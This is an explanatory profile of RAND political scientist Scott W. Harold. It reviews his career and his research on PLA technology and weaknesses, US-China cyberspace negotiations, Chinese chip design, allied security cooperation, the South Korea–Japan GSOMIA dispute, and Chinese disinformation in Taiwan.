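# Scott W. Harold: Career and Views on China, East Asian Security and AI Competition

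## Who is Scott W. Harold, and what posts has he held?

Scott W. Harold is a senior political scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit research institution that does much of its work for the federal government. He studies the foreign and defence policies of China, Japan, North and South Korea, Taiwan and Oceania. Much of his writing is about the US-China rivalry and what US allies can do in it. In 2025 he argued that South Korea is a key US partner in competing with China over artificial intelligence. Apart from about two years at the Pentagon, he has worked at RAND since 2008.

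### Education and dissertation

Harold earned a bachelor's degree in international relations at Michigan State University, then a master's and a doctorate in political science at Columbia University, according to his RAND staff profile. He is fluent in Mandarin. The profile doesn't mention Korean or Japanese, so he probably relies more on translations, English-language contacts and co-authors when he writes about debates in Seoul or Tokyo than when he writes about those in Beijing.

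His doctoral supervisor seems to have been Andrew J. Nathan, a scholar of Chinese politics. The evidence is Academic Tree's *Andrew J. Nathan*, an entry in a user-edited database of academic lineages, which lists Harold with the year 2008. If that is right, he finished his doctorate the same year he joined RAND, after two years working in Washington.

The dissertation is about how China's leaders decided to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade. In July 1986, China applied to rejoin the WTO's forerunner, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). According to a law-journal article, *Gatt Membership for China?*, China's leaders wanted the international standing that came with membership and expected to export more, and many policymakers saw entry as part of economic reform at home. After fifteen years of negotiations, China became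 a member on 11 December 2001. As Morrison notes in *China and the World Trade Organization*, it agreed to liberalise its trade significantly in return.

China's leaders accepted the terms of World Trade Organization membership despite opposition at home, which is a puzzle for political scientists. Possible explanations include foreign pressure, bargaining among ministries and industries, and the choice of a few top leaders. Hongyi Harry Lai, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argued for the last of these in a study of the 1999 agreement that opened the way to membership. In his account, a closed circle of top leaders went around the opposition. President Jiang Zemin and Premier Zhu Rongji thought membership would improve China's foreign relations, its terms of trade, the results of reform and its leverage over Taiwan. Because the decision was made in secret, the government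 then had to teach officials and the public the rules and get them to comply.

That is Lai's answer and may not be Harold's. Harold's published biographies give the subject of his thesis but not its conclusion. One of them, *Scott Warren Harold*, published on GlobalSecurity.org's SitRep blog in about 2012, describes it as a thesis on "foreign policy decision-making". The phrase suggests that he treated accession as a diplomatic choice as well as an economic one, which would fit his later work. It is weak evidence for anything more.

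### Brookings, RAND and the Pentagon

Harold was a senior research analyst at the Brookings Institution's John L. Thornton China Center, part of the Washington think tank, from 2006 to 2008. He began writing there about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's ruling Communist Party. In the winter of 2007, he and Cheng Li, a specialist in Chinese elite politics, published an article on China's new military elite.

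He moved to RAND in August 2008 and stayed until March 2022. RAND now says he worked there "as a senior political scientist", but he did not hold that rank from the start. The SitRep biography lists him as an "Associate Political Scientist", and The Cipher Brief's *Scott Harold*, which dates from after the 2016 US presidential election, lists him as "a political scientist". Of these biographies, only ChinaFile's, last updated in January 2019, includes the word "senior". He was probably promoted between the last two, but the timing is uncertain because short biographies go out of date and editors trim titles.

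Harold was already writing on a wide range of subjects at the junior rank, as the publications in the SitRep biography show. He had written a study of relations between China and Iran with Alireza Nader and, as guest editor, the introduction to a 2011 issue of the journal *China Perspectives* on the modernisation of the PLA. He had also published an article on Ieodo, a submerged rock in waters where the maritime claims of China and South Korea overlap. He treated the rock as a sign of the growing importance of sovereignty disputes between the two countries, and discussed the United States' role in them. These publications touch on nearly every subject of his later work except advanced technology.

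From 2015 to 2019 he was also associate director of RAND's Center for Asia Pacific Policy. This was a management post alongside his research.

He left in 2022 for the Department of Defense, where he was a senior advisor to the deputy assistant secretary of defense for East Asia until 2024. A deputy assistant secretary runs the Pentagon's policy office for a region, several levels below the secretary of defense. Because Harold was an advisor to that official, readers cannot credit him with particular decisions of the Biden administration or treat his later papers as statements of its views. But when he writes about alliance management after 2024, he has seen some of it from inside the government.

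He returned to RAND in April 2024. As of December 2026, he is a senior political scientist there and a professor of policy analysis at the RAND School of Public Policy, RAND's graduate school.

### Teaching and fellowships

Harold has taught in Georgetown University's Security Studies Program since 2006, two years before he joined RAND. He has also been an adjunct professor at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs and at George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs. Before the professorship, he was on the faculty of the RAND school when it was called the Pardee RAND Graduate School.

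Harold was a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York membership organisation and think tank, from 2012 to 2017. He was a visiting fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin in 2018 and at the Institut Montaigne, a think tank in Paris, in July 2019. Institut Montaigne's author page, *Scott W. Harold*, lists three pieces from 2019 that came out of his stay there, on US arms sales to Taiwan, the dispute between South Korea and Japan, and transatlantic cooperation in the competition with China. A fourth piece, written with Justin Hodiak and published in September 2020, examines whether China could make its semiconductor industry self-reliant through chip design, an early treatment of the subject behind his later work on AI.

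His other two fellowships concern Japan. He was in the fifth cohort of the Mansfield Foundation's U.S.–Japan Network for the Future, which brings together American specialists on Japan. In 2024 he won the Council on Foreign Relations' Hitachi International Affairs Fellowship, which supports research stays in Japan.

### RAND and its publications

Texts with Harold's name on them vary in how far they give his own opinion, depending on the type of text and who paid for it. Judging this takes some knowledge of RAND.

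RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research project backed by the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its name is a contraction of "research and development". Its four federally funded research and development centres are independent bodies that study national and homeland security for the US government. Some of RAND's research is classified, but most is available free of charge.

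Its accounts show where the money comes from. In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, as RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* record, revenue and investment gains came to $555.7 million:

| Source | Fiscal 2024 ($ million) | Fiscal 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | 426.5 | 426.2 |
| Contributions | 32.7 | 96.7 |
| Investment income and gains | 49.2 | 30.1 |
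| Other income | 2.3 | 2.7 |

US federal agencies supplied 92 per cent of the contract and grant revenue that RAND earned in the United States, up from 89 per cent a year earlier. Federal money made up at most about 71 per cent of RAND's total revenue of $555.7 million. Contributions to RAND almost tripled in a single year.

RAND says it takes its research topics largely from the requests of clients and grantmakers, and uses gifts and its endowment for projects that are too new or too urgent to find a client. A series of commissioned reports on Chinese cyber policy, for example, is therefore partly a record of what US officials wanted to know at the time, and weaker evidence of what Harold would have chosen to study. RAND's sponsors also include allied governments and their ministries, foundations, universities and private companies. Because Harold writes about the value of allies, it makes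 sense to check who funded a study before weighing its conclusions.

Readers can usually find out who funded a RAND publication. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, introduced in 1997 and last revised in 2022, require research teams to report their sources of support, assumptions, methods and limitations where feasible. The funding information is normally in a short note. In one paper on research methods, RAND credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations", which means that no client commissioned the work. RAND also prints a notice that its publications "do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its research clients and sponsors". This notice separates the sponsor's views from the text, but it doesn't identify whose views the text contains when there are several authors.

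A RAND research report is a full study, often commissioned by a client and written by a team. A fair example is the report by Garber, Smith and colleagues, which has seven authors and 57 pages and comes from a programme of RAND's National Security Research Division. An Expert Insights paper is shorter and gives its authors' perspective on a current policy question, but it isn't necessarily one person's opinion. One by Posard, Helmus and three co-authors is 24 pages long. The catalogue lists it as "commentary" and the Garber and Smith paper as "report". These two examples don't establish a standard length for either type.

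Findings in Harold's research reports belong to the team, and can be attributed to him only if the report says who wrote which chapter. An Expert Insights paper is closer to his own judgement, though he shares it with any co-authors. The work he publishes alone is the best guide to his views. His RAND profile lists eight selected works, all from 2016 to 2019. He wrote seven of them alone, and most of those appeared outside RAND, in places such as *Foreign Affairs*, *The Diplomat*, *The National Interest* and the journal *Asia Policy*. He wrote the eighth with his RAND colleague Jeffrey W. Hornung. The profile links to 107 items under his name, so these eight are a small sample, which either RAND or Harold chose.

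RAND states that it does "not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes", but Harold does in the articles he publishes elsewhere under his own name. In 2019 he published "Why South Korea Should Re-think GSOMIA Withdrawal", a title that is itself a recommendation to a foreign government. GSOMIA is a pact under which South Korea and Japan share military intelligence. These articles don't contradict RAND's policy, because a research institution can stay neutral while its staff argue in magazines. But it would be a mistake to quote such an article as RAND's position, or to assume that a cautious passage in a team report is Harold's full view.

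### Work for Congress

RAND researchers often testify before Congress, and RAND files their statements in a separate testimony series. The series covers statements to legislative committees, government-appointed commissions and panels, and private oversight bodies. RAND's web labels can be misleading. For example, the page for Hoffman (2001), *Preparing for the War on Terrorism*, is headed "Expert Insights" although the text is a statement to a House subcommittee and belongs to the testimony series.

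Harold's profile lists no testimony of this kind. In May 2016, he and Martin Libicki, a RAND specialist in cyberwarfare, gave what RAND calls a congressional briefing on the differing perspectives and interests of the United States and China in cyberspace. RAND arranges these briefings on Capitol Hill so that its experts can present findings to lawmakers, their staff and other invited people, whereas witnesses testify at hearings held by a committee or commission. Harold was also on the team that wrote a 2015 report on the PLA's weaknesses, commissioned by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that Congress created to monitor relations with China. His work on the report does not make him a witness before the commission.

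## What has he found about China's use of technology?

Harold's main finding is that the PLA chooses technology to suit the wars the Communist Party might order it to fight. It copies foreign equipment and methods when they are useful and cheap to adapt, develops its own when nothing foreign is suitable, and ignores some of what the US military has. He made this argument in a 2018 study he wrote alone for the US Air Force. He co-wrote his other main work on Chinese technology, which covers the PLA's weaknesses, cyberspace and computer chips.

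### Copying, innovating and declining to compete

Harold (2018), in *Defeat, Not Merely Compete*, asked how far a wish to compete with the US Air Force shapes China's military aerospace forces, meaning its aircraft, drones, missiles and satellites. He defines competing as deliberately trying to keep up with, match and if possible exceed a rival. A military can compete by copying or innovating. Copying includes stealing or imitating foreign designs and ways of operating, even if the PLA adapts them afterwards. Innovating means developing a technology largely independently or solving a military problem in a new way. He treats the two as a spectrum because a force can use a copied aircraft in an original way.

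He started with Chinese military writings, but they gave broad goals and seldom explained particular choices. So in the summer of 2017 he interviewed more than a dozen American specialists on the PLA, who spoke anonymously and without using classified material. Much of his account of China's reasons is therefore what American experts inferred from what the PLA has bought, built and said. The experts also disagreed. One saw little copying of the US military, while another saw "a lot of imitation across the board". Harold adds that open sources cannot prove that any particular Chinese aircraft is a direct copy.

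He thinks the PLA prefers to copy when it can, because copying is faster and cheaper. It is known for copying foreign fighters and drones, but it seems to have copied organisation too. In reforms that began in late 2015, China turned its military regions into theatre commands, which direct forces from several services in a war. The army, navy and air force now mainly organise, train and equip those forces. The United States divides the work in much the same way, and some leading PLA specialists think China drew on the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the US military. The PLA adapted the model to one-party rule by keeping its political commissars, the party's officers within the ranks, who have no US equivalent.

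The same reforms put China's space, cyber and electronic warfare units into a single Strategic Support Force. In the US, each service built its own information warfare units, which joint commands then combined. Harold called China's approach innovative but said it was too early to know whether it would work. China dissolved the force in April 2024 and divided its work among separate forces, which suggests that its leaders were not satisfied with it.

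Harold's best example of innovation is the PLA's use of missiles. In the 1990s, a well-defended enemy would probably have shot down China's fighter-bombers before they reached their targets. The PLA instead built non-nuclear ballistic missiles with ranges of over 300 miles, and later realized that they might also hit aircraft carriers. Harold describes the new idea as using missiles in place of manned bombers. This is more accurate than one interviewee's claim that missiles of this kind were a Chinese innovation, since Iraq fired non-nuclear missiles of similar range in the 1991 Gulf War.

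History helps to explain why the missile force came up with this and the air force did not. The air force relied on Soviet aircraft and help in its early years, and it was under suspicion for years after an alleged coup attempt against Mao Zedong in 1971. The missile and space programmes had money, time and political protection, even during the Cultural Revolution.

The US military has made heavy use of close air support, in which aircraft attack enemy troops who are near friendly ones, but China has mostly declined to compete in it. The PLA has no recent experience of close ground combat and expects to fight a rival air force or navy, so it has put little effort into this mission. Where it does need such support, it seems to plan on using missiles. One interviewee thought the PLA has gaps like this because it doesn't want the capabilities, and that it could copy them if it did.

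The PLA may want other things that it can't copy. The same interviewee said that a military learns the logistics of a long campaign only by conducting one. Watching foreign wars also won't teach the PLA "dynamic targeting", which means finding and striking unplanned targets after the first few days of a war.

### Why "defeat, not merely compete"?

Harold concludes that the PLA is competing with the US military to achieve political goals set by the party, not to match it for its own sake. After keeping the party in power, the most important of these goals is to absorb Taiwan, by force if necessary, and the greatest military obstacle is US intervention. The PLA therefore must be able to keep the United States out of a war, or to beat it if it comes in. Harold thinks the PLA would much prefer to deter the United States, so "defeat" in the study's title includes winning without a fight.

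This explains why China's investment has been uneven. By 2018 it had prioritised advanced fighters, missiles, air defences and satellites, which matter most in a war near its coast. It had put less into tanker aircraft, which matter more to a country that fights far from home. According to one interviewee, the accidental US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 also drove the PLA's search for weapons that could "look far, shoot far, and shoot accurately". China had been unable to respond, and its leaders felt humiliated.

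Harold looked for influences on Chinese aerospace power other than the United States, including rivalry with Russia, Japan and India, and found little evidence that they mattered. But the US Air Force had commissioned the study to examine competition with the United States, and all the interviewees were American. This may have made the United States look more central than it would to Chinese planners.

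The account is also hard to refute, because one can always say that the PLA copied what its missions required and ignored the rest. It makes predictions only once someone has specified those missions independently of what the PLA copies. One such prediction is that as China's interests abroad grow, it will buy more of what the US Air Force uses for distant operations. Several interviewees expected this, and Harold noted that the PLA had already begun to seek more transport and refuelling aircraft.

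### How strong is the PLA?

In the same study, Harold points out that since the mid-1990s the PLA had repeatedly met or beaten the most optimistic forecasts of its progress in aerospace. *China's Incomplete Military Transformation* (Chase, Engstrom et al., 2015), a report he co-wrote for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argued that analysts had paid too little attention to the PLA's remaining weaknesses. His other co-authors were Tai Ming Cheung, Kristen Gunness, Susan Puska and Samuel Berkowitz.

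They considered a force weak if it could not perform a mission, ran a high risk of failing, or succeeded inefficiently. To find weaknesses, they read Chinese military textbooks and more than 300 recent articles from party and military journals and newspapers, then compared them with foreign assessments. They found institutional problems, such as outdated command structures, poorly qualified personnel and corruption. They also found gaps in combat capability, including logistics, anti-submarine warfare and joint operations, in which several services fight as one force. These problems raised the risk of failure in a war over Taiwan and in protecting distant sea lanes.

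Censors control the Chinese publications, and Chase and colleagues acknowledged that the self-criticism might serve Xi Jinping's political purposes. They doubted that it was mainly deception, because articles that misled foreigners would also mislead the PLA's own officers. Some of the foreign assessments drew on the same Chinese texts, so the team tried not to count those assessments as confirmation.

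The 2015 findings can be checked against *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study published in November 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They drew partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and other countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. They found that China had improved in almost every area, but the weaknesses they list are much like those from 2015.

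| Area | Chase and colleagues, 2015 | Jones and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Outdated structures | Standing joint commands exist, but shared command with political commissars could slow decisions, and purges have removed many commanders |
| Joint operations | Below the level the PLA wants | Reforms will help, but problems are likely in a major war |
| Anti-submarine warfare | Deficient | Still a serious weakness, though the navy is working on it |
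| Transport and logistics | Too little strategic airlift, weak logistics | Airlift and sealift still relatively limited, few overseas bases |
| Corruption | Widespread in the defence industry and a problem in the forces | Endemic, with risks of defective weapons and falsified training records |

The 2015 team was right about where the PLA's problems lay, and several have lasted more than a decade. The PLA isn't necessarily as weak as it was, though, because most of the 2026 problems concern how well it would perform in a hard war or far from China, and few are things it can't do at all. Jones and colleagues also list dynamic targeting as a possible weakness, which fits what Harold's interviewee said in 2017 about skills a military can't learn by watching.

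The two studies are not fully independent. Seth Jones directed the RAND centre that produced the 2015 report, and Michael Chase, apparently that report's lead author, reviewed a draft of the CSIS study. Both teams also set out to find weaknesses. The newer study is still useful confirmation because it relies partly on people who have encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land.

Whether China goes to war depends partly on what its leaders believe about these problems. A second team report, *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, 2023), examined those beliefs. Harold wrote it with Cozad, Engstrom, Timothy Heath, Sale Lilly, Edmund Burke, Julia Brackup and Derek Grossman. An office of the US defence secretary sponsored it.

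The PLA sees modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, networks, commanders and weapons, so it judges the military balance by comparing such systems rather than counting ships or aircraft. It studies other countries' wars to learn what these systems need, and expects them to rely more on automation and AI. Cozad and colleagues found that the PLA considers itself weaker than the US military by this standard, even though its weapons have improved. Its self-assessments also cover political reliability and the ability to mobilise, which US assessments rarely cover. One official slogan, the "Five Incapables", lists what many commanders cannot do, such as judge a situation or deal with the unexpected.

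The team concluded that such doubts would probably make Xi less willing to use force in many situations. That is plausible, but the team inferred it from public criticism, which is routine in the PLA and may partly serve to discipline officers. The team did not check whether the criticism was accurate. It also finished its research in December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave the PLA another large war to study.

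### Bargaining over cyberspace

China can also get foreign technology by breaking into computer networks. A former head of the US National Security Agency estimated that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs $300 billion a year, though a CSIS estimate was about a tenth of that. The US and Chinese governments began formal talks on cyberspace in 2013, but China broke them off in 2014 after the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking.

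In *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (2016), Harold, Libicki and Cevallos asked whether negotiations could resume and what each side might trade. Donors and RAND's allowance for independent research helped pay for the report, so the authors probably chose the subject themselves. In May 2015 they interviewed more than 30 officials, military officers and scholars in Beijing. They also drew on nine rounds of unofficial talks held since 2009 between American and Chinese experts, which two of the authors had attended.

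The interviews suggested that a deal over economic espionage, the theft of business secrets for commercial gain, was unlikely. The Chinese interviewees hardly knew what they wanted in return. One thought cyberspace was among the top five issues for the United States but not in the top ten for China. Some requests, such as US action against websites critical of the Chinese Communist Party, would have violated the US Constitution. The interviewees showed little interest even in limiting US spying on China.

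Harold and colleagues attribute this partly to different ideas about rules. In their simplified account, US officials tend to see international norms as fair limits on everyone, whereas Chinese officials tend to see them as a product of power. Each side then distrusts the other's motives, with Americans seeing China's behaviour as cynical and the Chinese seeing US behaviour as hypocritical.

The authors saw more chance of agreement on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. They suggested a deal with three parts:

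- Neither country would attack the other's critical infrastructure through cyberspace.
- Neither would spy on it through cyberspace.
- Both would accept a process for deciding who was responsible for a violation, and an offender would face consequences.

The ban on spying follows from the ban on attacks, because each country could otherwise prepare an attack and call it intelligence gathering. An intruder who wants to shut down a power grid usually has to get into its computers first and leave hidden code there. A spy does the same, so the victim can't tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

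Neither promise is worth much unless both sides agree on how to establish violations. Governments can deny an intrusion, and a third party can route one through Chinese or American servers. The two countries were also unequal in their ability to trace intruders. The United States believed it could catch China cheating, but China did not believe it could do the same. From China's perspective, a deal without a trusted process would have meant that only China was found in violation.

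The interviewees liked the ban on attacks. They neither endorsed nor rejected the ban on spying, and several said that China would need to get better at tracing intrusions. The authors considered a joint investigating body, but feared that its Chinese members would not be free to find against their own government, so they preferred a neutral third party. They also proposed that the United States help China to trace intrusions if China agreed to accept the resulting evidence and prosecute offenders. The interviewees liked this idea. As a precedent, the authors noted that the United States had encouraged other nuclear powers to adopt locks that prevent the unauthorised use of their weapons.

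The help might also teach Chinese hackers how to hide. Harold and colleagues thought this would do the United States little harm, since China denied responsibility even when the evidence was strong. They also thought the deal could change China's incentives on economic espionage without banning it directly. If China had to answer for intrusions, its hackers would need to take more care over each one, and some thefts of business secrets would no longer be worth the trouble or risk. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it depends on China punishing its own hackers on the basis of evidence it had always rejected. Harold and colleagues also thought a broad and lasting agreement was unlikely in the near to middle term.

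In September 2015, as the report was going to press, Xi and President Barack Obama announced a deal on economic espionage. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. In a postscript, the authors said they had not expected the deal and suggested several possible reasons for it, including the threat of US sanctions, a fall in the value of what China was stealing, and a wish to control freelance hackers. The sanctions explanation fits their earlier argument that China would negotiate seriously only if refusing had worse consequences.

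The 2015 deal did not set up the mutually accepted monitoring system that the authors considered essential. By February 2016, the evidence that China was keeping its promise was mixed. Some observers thought the PLA had reduced its role in economic espionage and that China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, might have taken over. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with hacking companies in association with that ministry, and US officials said the hacking broke the 2015 commitment. China denied it, which returned the two sides to the dispute over proof that the authors had described.

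Greg Austin, a researcher at the EastWest Institute, mostly welcomed the report in *U.S./China Cyber Detente* (April 2016), as a sign that the two countries had a stronger shared interest in restraint than most people had thought. This reading is more hopeful than the report's conclusions support. Austin complained that hardly any research on the subject had examined how far the two countries depend on each other in cyberspace. In both, civilian networks such as banking and electricity are intertwined with military ones, so an attack on one could damage the other.

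This gap matters for the proposal by Harold and colleagues, who thought China might have more to lose economically than the United States if disputes escalated. They did not measure how much, so it is hard to say what China would give up in return for restraint. Austin wanted Chinese and American scholars to study the question together, hoping that both governments would then believe the answer.

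### Chip design

Harold returned to China's dependence on foreign technology in his 2020 article on chip design, *China's Semiconductor Industry*. His co-author, Justin Hodiak, is a RAND engineer with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, according to her Institut Montaigne author page, *Justin Hodiak*. Harold and Hodiak (2020) argued that US sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had exposed how much China's whole chip industry relied on foreign suppliers. They considered design the industry's strongest area and rated the best Chinese designers as world-class. But China depended on other countries for design software, key equipment and foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

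Design alone could not make China self-reliant, since a company without access to a foundry has no chips to sell. Huawei's later experience supports much of this. In 2023 it released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an advanced processor that its own subsidiary had designed and the Chinese foundry SMIC had made. The processor confirmed the strength of Chinese design and showed that a Chinese foundry could make more advanced chips than many people in Washington had expected. But SMIC had used foreign chipmaking machines, so China had reduced only one of the dependencies that Harold and Hodiak described.

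## How does he think the United States and its Asian allies should respond to China and North Korea?

Harold thinks the United States should encourage its Asian allies and partners to work with one another as well as with Washington. China and North Korea would then find it harder to bully them one at a time or turn them against each other. He also thinks the United States should openly challenge the Chinese Communist Party's ideas and its version of history.

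### Defence ties among US partners

Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea once had defence ties mainly with their ally, the United States. Since about 2000 they have also built ties with each other and with India, Indonesia and Vietnam, which have no alliance treaty with the United States. In *The Thickening Web of Asian Security Cooperation* (2019), Harold, Derek Grossman and five colleagues studied how and why these seven countries were building such ties. Harold led the project, and the MacArthur Foundation, a US charity, paid for it.

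The team used official documents, speeches, media reports and interviews to trace arms sales, joint weapons development, military exercises, high-level talks and intelligence agreements. Most of the seven countries were responding to China's growing power and assertiveness, but they had different aims.

| Country | Main aims, according to the team |
|---|---|
| Japan, Australia | To support a regional order built on US alliances and keep the United States committed to it |
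| South Korea | To support that order, especially under presidents Lee Myung-bak and Park Geun-hye |
| Philippines | To support that order under president Benigno Aquino III, and to have other partners if US commitment weakened |
| India, Indonesia, Vietnam | To resist Chinese coercion without relying too much on the United States |

Some of the cooperation had little to do with China. Countries work together to share the high cost of developing weapons, and because some governments and voters expect their country to play a larger part in the region.

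The team advised Washington to help its partners share intelligence for missile defence, track ships at sea, improve their cyber policy and train together. Much of this would help against gray-zone coercion, which is pressure on another state that stops short of open armed attack. For example, Chinese fishing boats with links to the state can poach in another country's waters without giving that country a reason to go to war. A country that can't find the boats, or has nothing to send after them, has to put up with the poaching. If its neighbours share what they know and help it patrol, China can no longer apply this pressure unopposed.

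The team also thought Indonesia deserved particular attention. They warned that cooperation might fail if US officials misunderstood why a partner wanted it, for instance by presenting it as a response to China when the partner had other reasons.

The study is better evidence that these ties were growing than that the countries would defend each other in a war, because agreements to train together or share intelligence don't commit them to fight. The team chose the seven countries because they reflected the trend, so the study is weaker evidence of how far the trend extended across Asia.

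### South Korea, Japan and GSOMIA

One of these ties nearly ended in 2019, the year the study came out. South Korea and Japan had signed the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA) in 2016 to share intelligence on North Korea directly, instead of through the United States as a 2014 arrangement required. That summer, they fell out over history and trade, and Japan restricted exports of certain chemicals to South Korea. On 22 August, President Moon Jae-in's government gave three months' notice that it would leave the agreement.

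South Korea said trust had broken down too far for it to exchange intelligence with Japan. Supporters of the decision also saw it as diplomatic leverage in the trade dispute, according to Pacific Forum's *GSOMIA vs. TISA*. Many South Koreans had long felt that the United States favoured Japan. In *Japan Must Accept South Korea's Olive Branch Over GSOMIA Security Pact* (2019), Korea specialist Kathryn Botto described how the dispute added to this feeling. South Korea had asked the United States to help with the trade dispute, but Washington stepped in only when GSOMIA was at risk.

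Harold and Hornung had already argued in 2018 that South Korea had its priorities wrong, in *South Korea's Real Fight Is with China, Not Japan*, published in the Asian affairs magazine The Diplomat. In his articles from these years, Harold noted that China had punished South Korea economically for accepting a US missile-defence battery. In July 2019, a joint Chinese and Russian air patrol entered the air defence identification zones of both South Korea and Japan, which he described as an attempt to exploit the quarrel between Seoul and Tokyo. Harold (2019) added in *South Korea–Japan Tensions Complicate U.S. Efforts to Leverage Allies* that the quarrel undercut US strategy and increased the risks to US allies.

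Shortly before the notice period ended, he gave four reasons for South Korea to stay, in *Why South Korea Should Rethink GSOMIA Withdrawal* (2019), also in The Diplomat:

- Relations with Japan were slowly improving, and leaving would set them back.
- South Korea had used the agreement several times since August, so it was still valuable.
- North Korea was still testing missiles and would see a withdrawal as weakness.
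- The United States believed that withdrawal would harm its own security and its alliance with South Korea.

He also pointed out that South Korea had just moved forward with a similar agreement with Thailand, which has much less intelligence to offer on North Korea than Japan does. He suggested that if South Korea stayed, the United States and Japan could quietly promise to do something in return.

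His best evidence is that the two countries kept using the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they could no longer share intelligence. Some South Koreans also had doubts. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *After Gsomia* noted that South Korea's own defence minister had acknowledged the agreement's strategic value. But this doesn't fully answer those who wanted to use the agreement as leverage, since a threat to leave works only if other countries care about it.

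Another article in the same magazine, *The US, Japan and South Korea Should Shelve GSOMIA for Now* (2019), took the opposite view. It argued that pressing South Korea to rejoin would deepen its doubts that Washington could be impartial, and that security cooperation should be a reward for better relations, whereas Harold expected cooperation to help improve them. Botto wanted South Korea to stay in the agreement but thought the public US pressure had exposed strains in the alliance that North Korea could exploit.

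South Korea postponed its withdrawal hours before the agreement was due to expire on 23 November. It fully restored the agreement in March 2023, after a change of government. That August, the leaders of South Korea, Japan and the United States met at Camp David, and their armed forces began to work together more closely than ever. Harold had wanted roughly this kind of cooperation, though the Quincy Institute's *The U.S.–Japan–South Korea Trilateral Partnership* warned that closer military ties could backfire.

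### North Korea's political warfare

Harold thinks North Korea is good at dividing the three countries. In *Countering North Korea's Political Warfare* (2018), written for The Diplomat at the time of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, he treated the North's decision to take part as political warfare, meaning an attempt to weaken its opponents through diplomacy and propaganda.

In his account, North Korea exploited Moon's difficulties. Moon hoped for reunification through dialogue and wanted the Games to succeed. He also feared that the United States might attack North Korea and start a war that would harm South Korea. On 1 January 2018, the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, hinted that he might send a delegation. South Korea welcomed the idea at once and asked the United States to suspend or delay the two countries' annual military exercises. It also agreed to pay for the North's 550 athletes,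 coaches and cheerleaders, which meant bending sanctions rules.

North Korea gave up little in return. Harold thought the episode had damaged US and Japanese trust in Moon, whose approval rating fell more steeply than at any time since he took office.

He wanted the United States, Japan and South Korea to coordinate more closely. He suggested reviving the Trilateral Coordination and Oversight Group, which the three countries had used in the 1990s to work out a common approach to North Korea. He thought the United States would have to take the lead because the other two were unlikely to. He also wanted South Korea and Japan to show solidarity in public even while they disagreed about history and territory.

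Harold inferred North Korea's plan largely from its statements and what it gained, so his account may make Kim look more calculating than he was. He also worried mainly about South Korea breaking with its allies, but in June 2018 President Donald Trump himself met Kim and suspended major exercises with South Korea. However, North Korea kept its nuclear weapons and was testing missiles again in 2019, which fits Harold's view that it wanted to buy time.

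### Competing with China over ideas

Harold argued in "Winning the Ideological Competition with China", a 2019 article in the South Korean journal The Asan Forum, that ideology matters in the US-China rivalry. As evidence, he cited Xi's campaigns for ideological control at home, China's promotion of its own development model and its exports of surveillance technology to other authoritarian governments. He disagreed with the many China specialists who think that the rivalry is about national interests or the balance of power, and that ordinary diplomacy can manage it. He contrasted his view with those of several well-known scholars and of two teams at RAND, one of which had called China a "conditional supporter" of the international order.

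Harold used "winning" to mean that one side's values and institutions increasingly shape the world. He thought the best result for the United States would be for China to become a liberal democracy. He wanted Washington to challenge the Chinese Communist Party where it was most vulnerable. For example, the party's own policies caused the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which killed an estimated 30 to 45 million people, but the party blames bad weather. It also takes credit for lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, though other Asian countries reduced poverty earlier without communist rule.

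Harold thought the rule of law might appeal to Chinese audiences more than human rights, which are more abstract and which the party has spent decades portraying as Western. He added that the United States couldn't rely on ideals alone, because poor countries also need development and security.

His riskiest idea was to question China's claims to Tibet, Xinjiang and other territory. Chinese official histories already accuse foreign powers of wanting to carve up the country, and Harold acknowledged that questioning these claims could make it harder to encourage Chinese people to demand democracy. He also cited Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese specialist who wrote a chapter for a 2017 RAND volume Harold edited on gray-zone coercion. Fukuda suggested attacking the party's legitimacy to deter China from pressuring Japan, but warned that this could lead to escalation.

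Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued in CSIS's *Are the United States and China in an Ideological Competition?*, an edited panel discussion, that China has not tried to export revolution since Mao, and wants instead to protect the party's rule and make the world safe for autocracy. Harold's view is closer to this than his tone suggests. He too thought that the party had no wish to make the United States communist, and mainly wanted it to stop promoting values that threatened the party's hold on power. But if the party is acting largely out of fear for its survival, a US campaign against its legitimacy might make the party more hostile, and Harold doesn't say much about how to avoid this.

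### Disinformation in Taiwan

China also spreads false stories to weaken its opponents. Harold, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Hornung (2021), in *Chinese Disinformation Efforts on Social Media*, asked how China might use such stories against the United States and its armed forces in a crisis. The US Air Force Special Operations Command commissioned the study. Harold and his co-authors read Chinese military writings and spent a week in Taiwan in early 2019, where they met more than 75 officials, academics, campaigners and other specialists.

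They concluded that China was using Taiwan as a test bed. The results had been limited and more political than military. In 2017, for example, a Chinese content farm (a website that mass-produces articles to attract readers) started a rumour that Taiwan's government planned to ban incense, firecrackers and "ghost money", the paper that people burn as an offering. About 10,000 people marched in protest.

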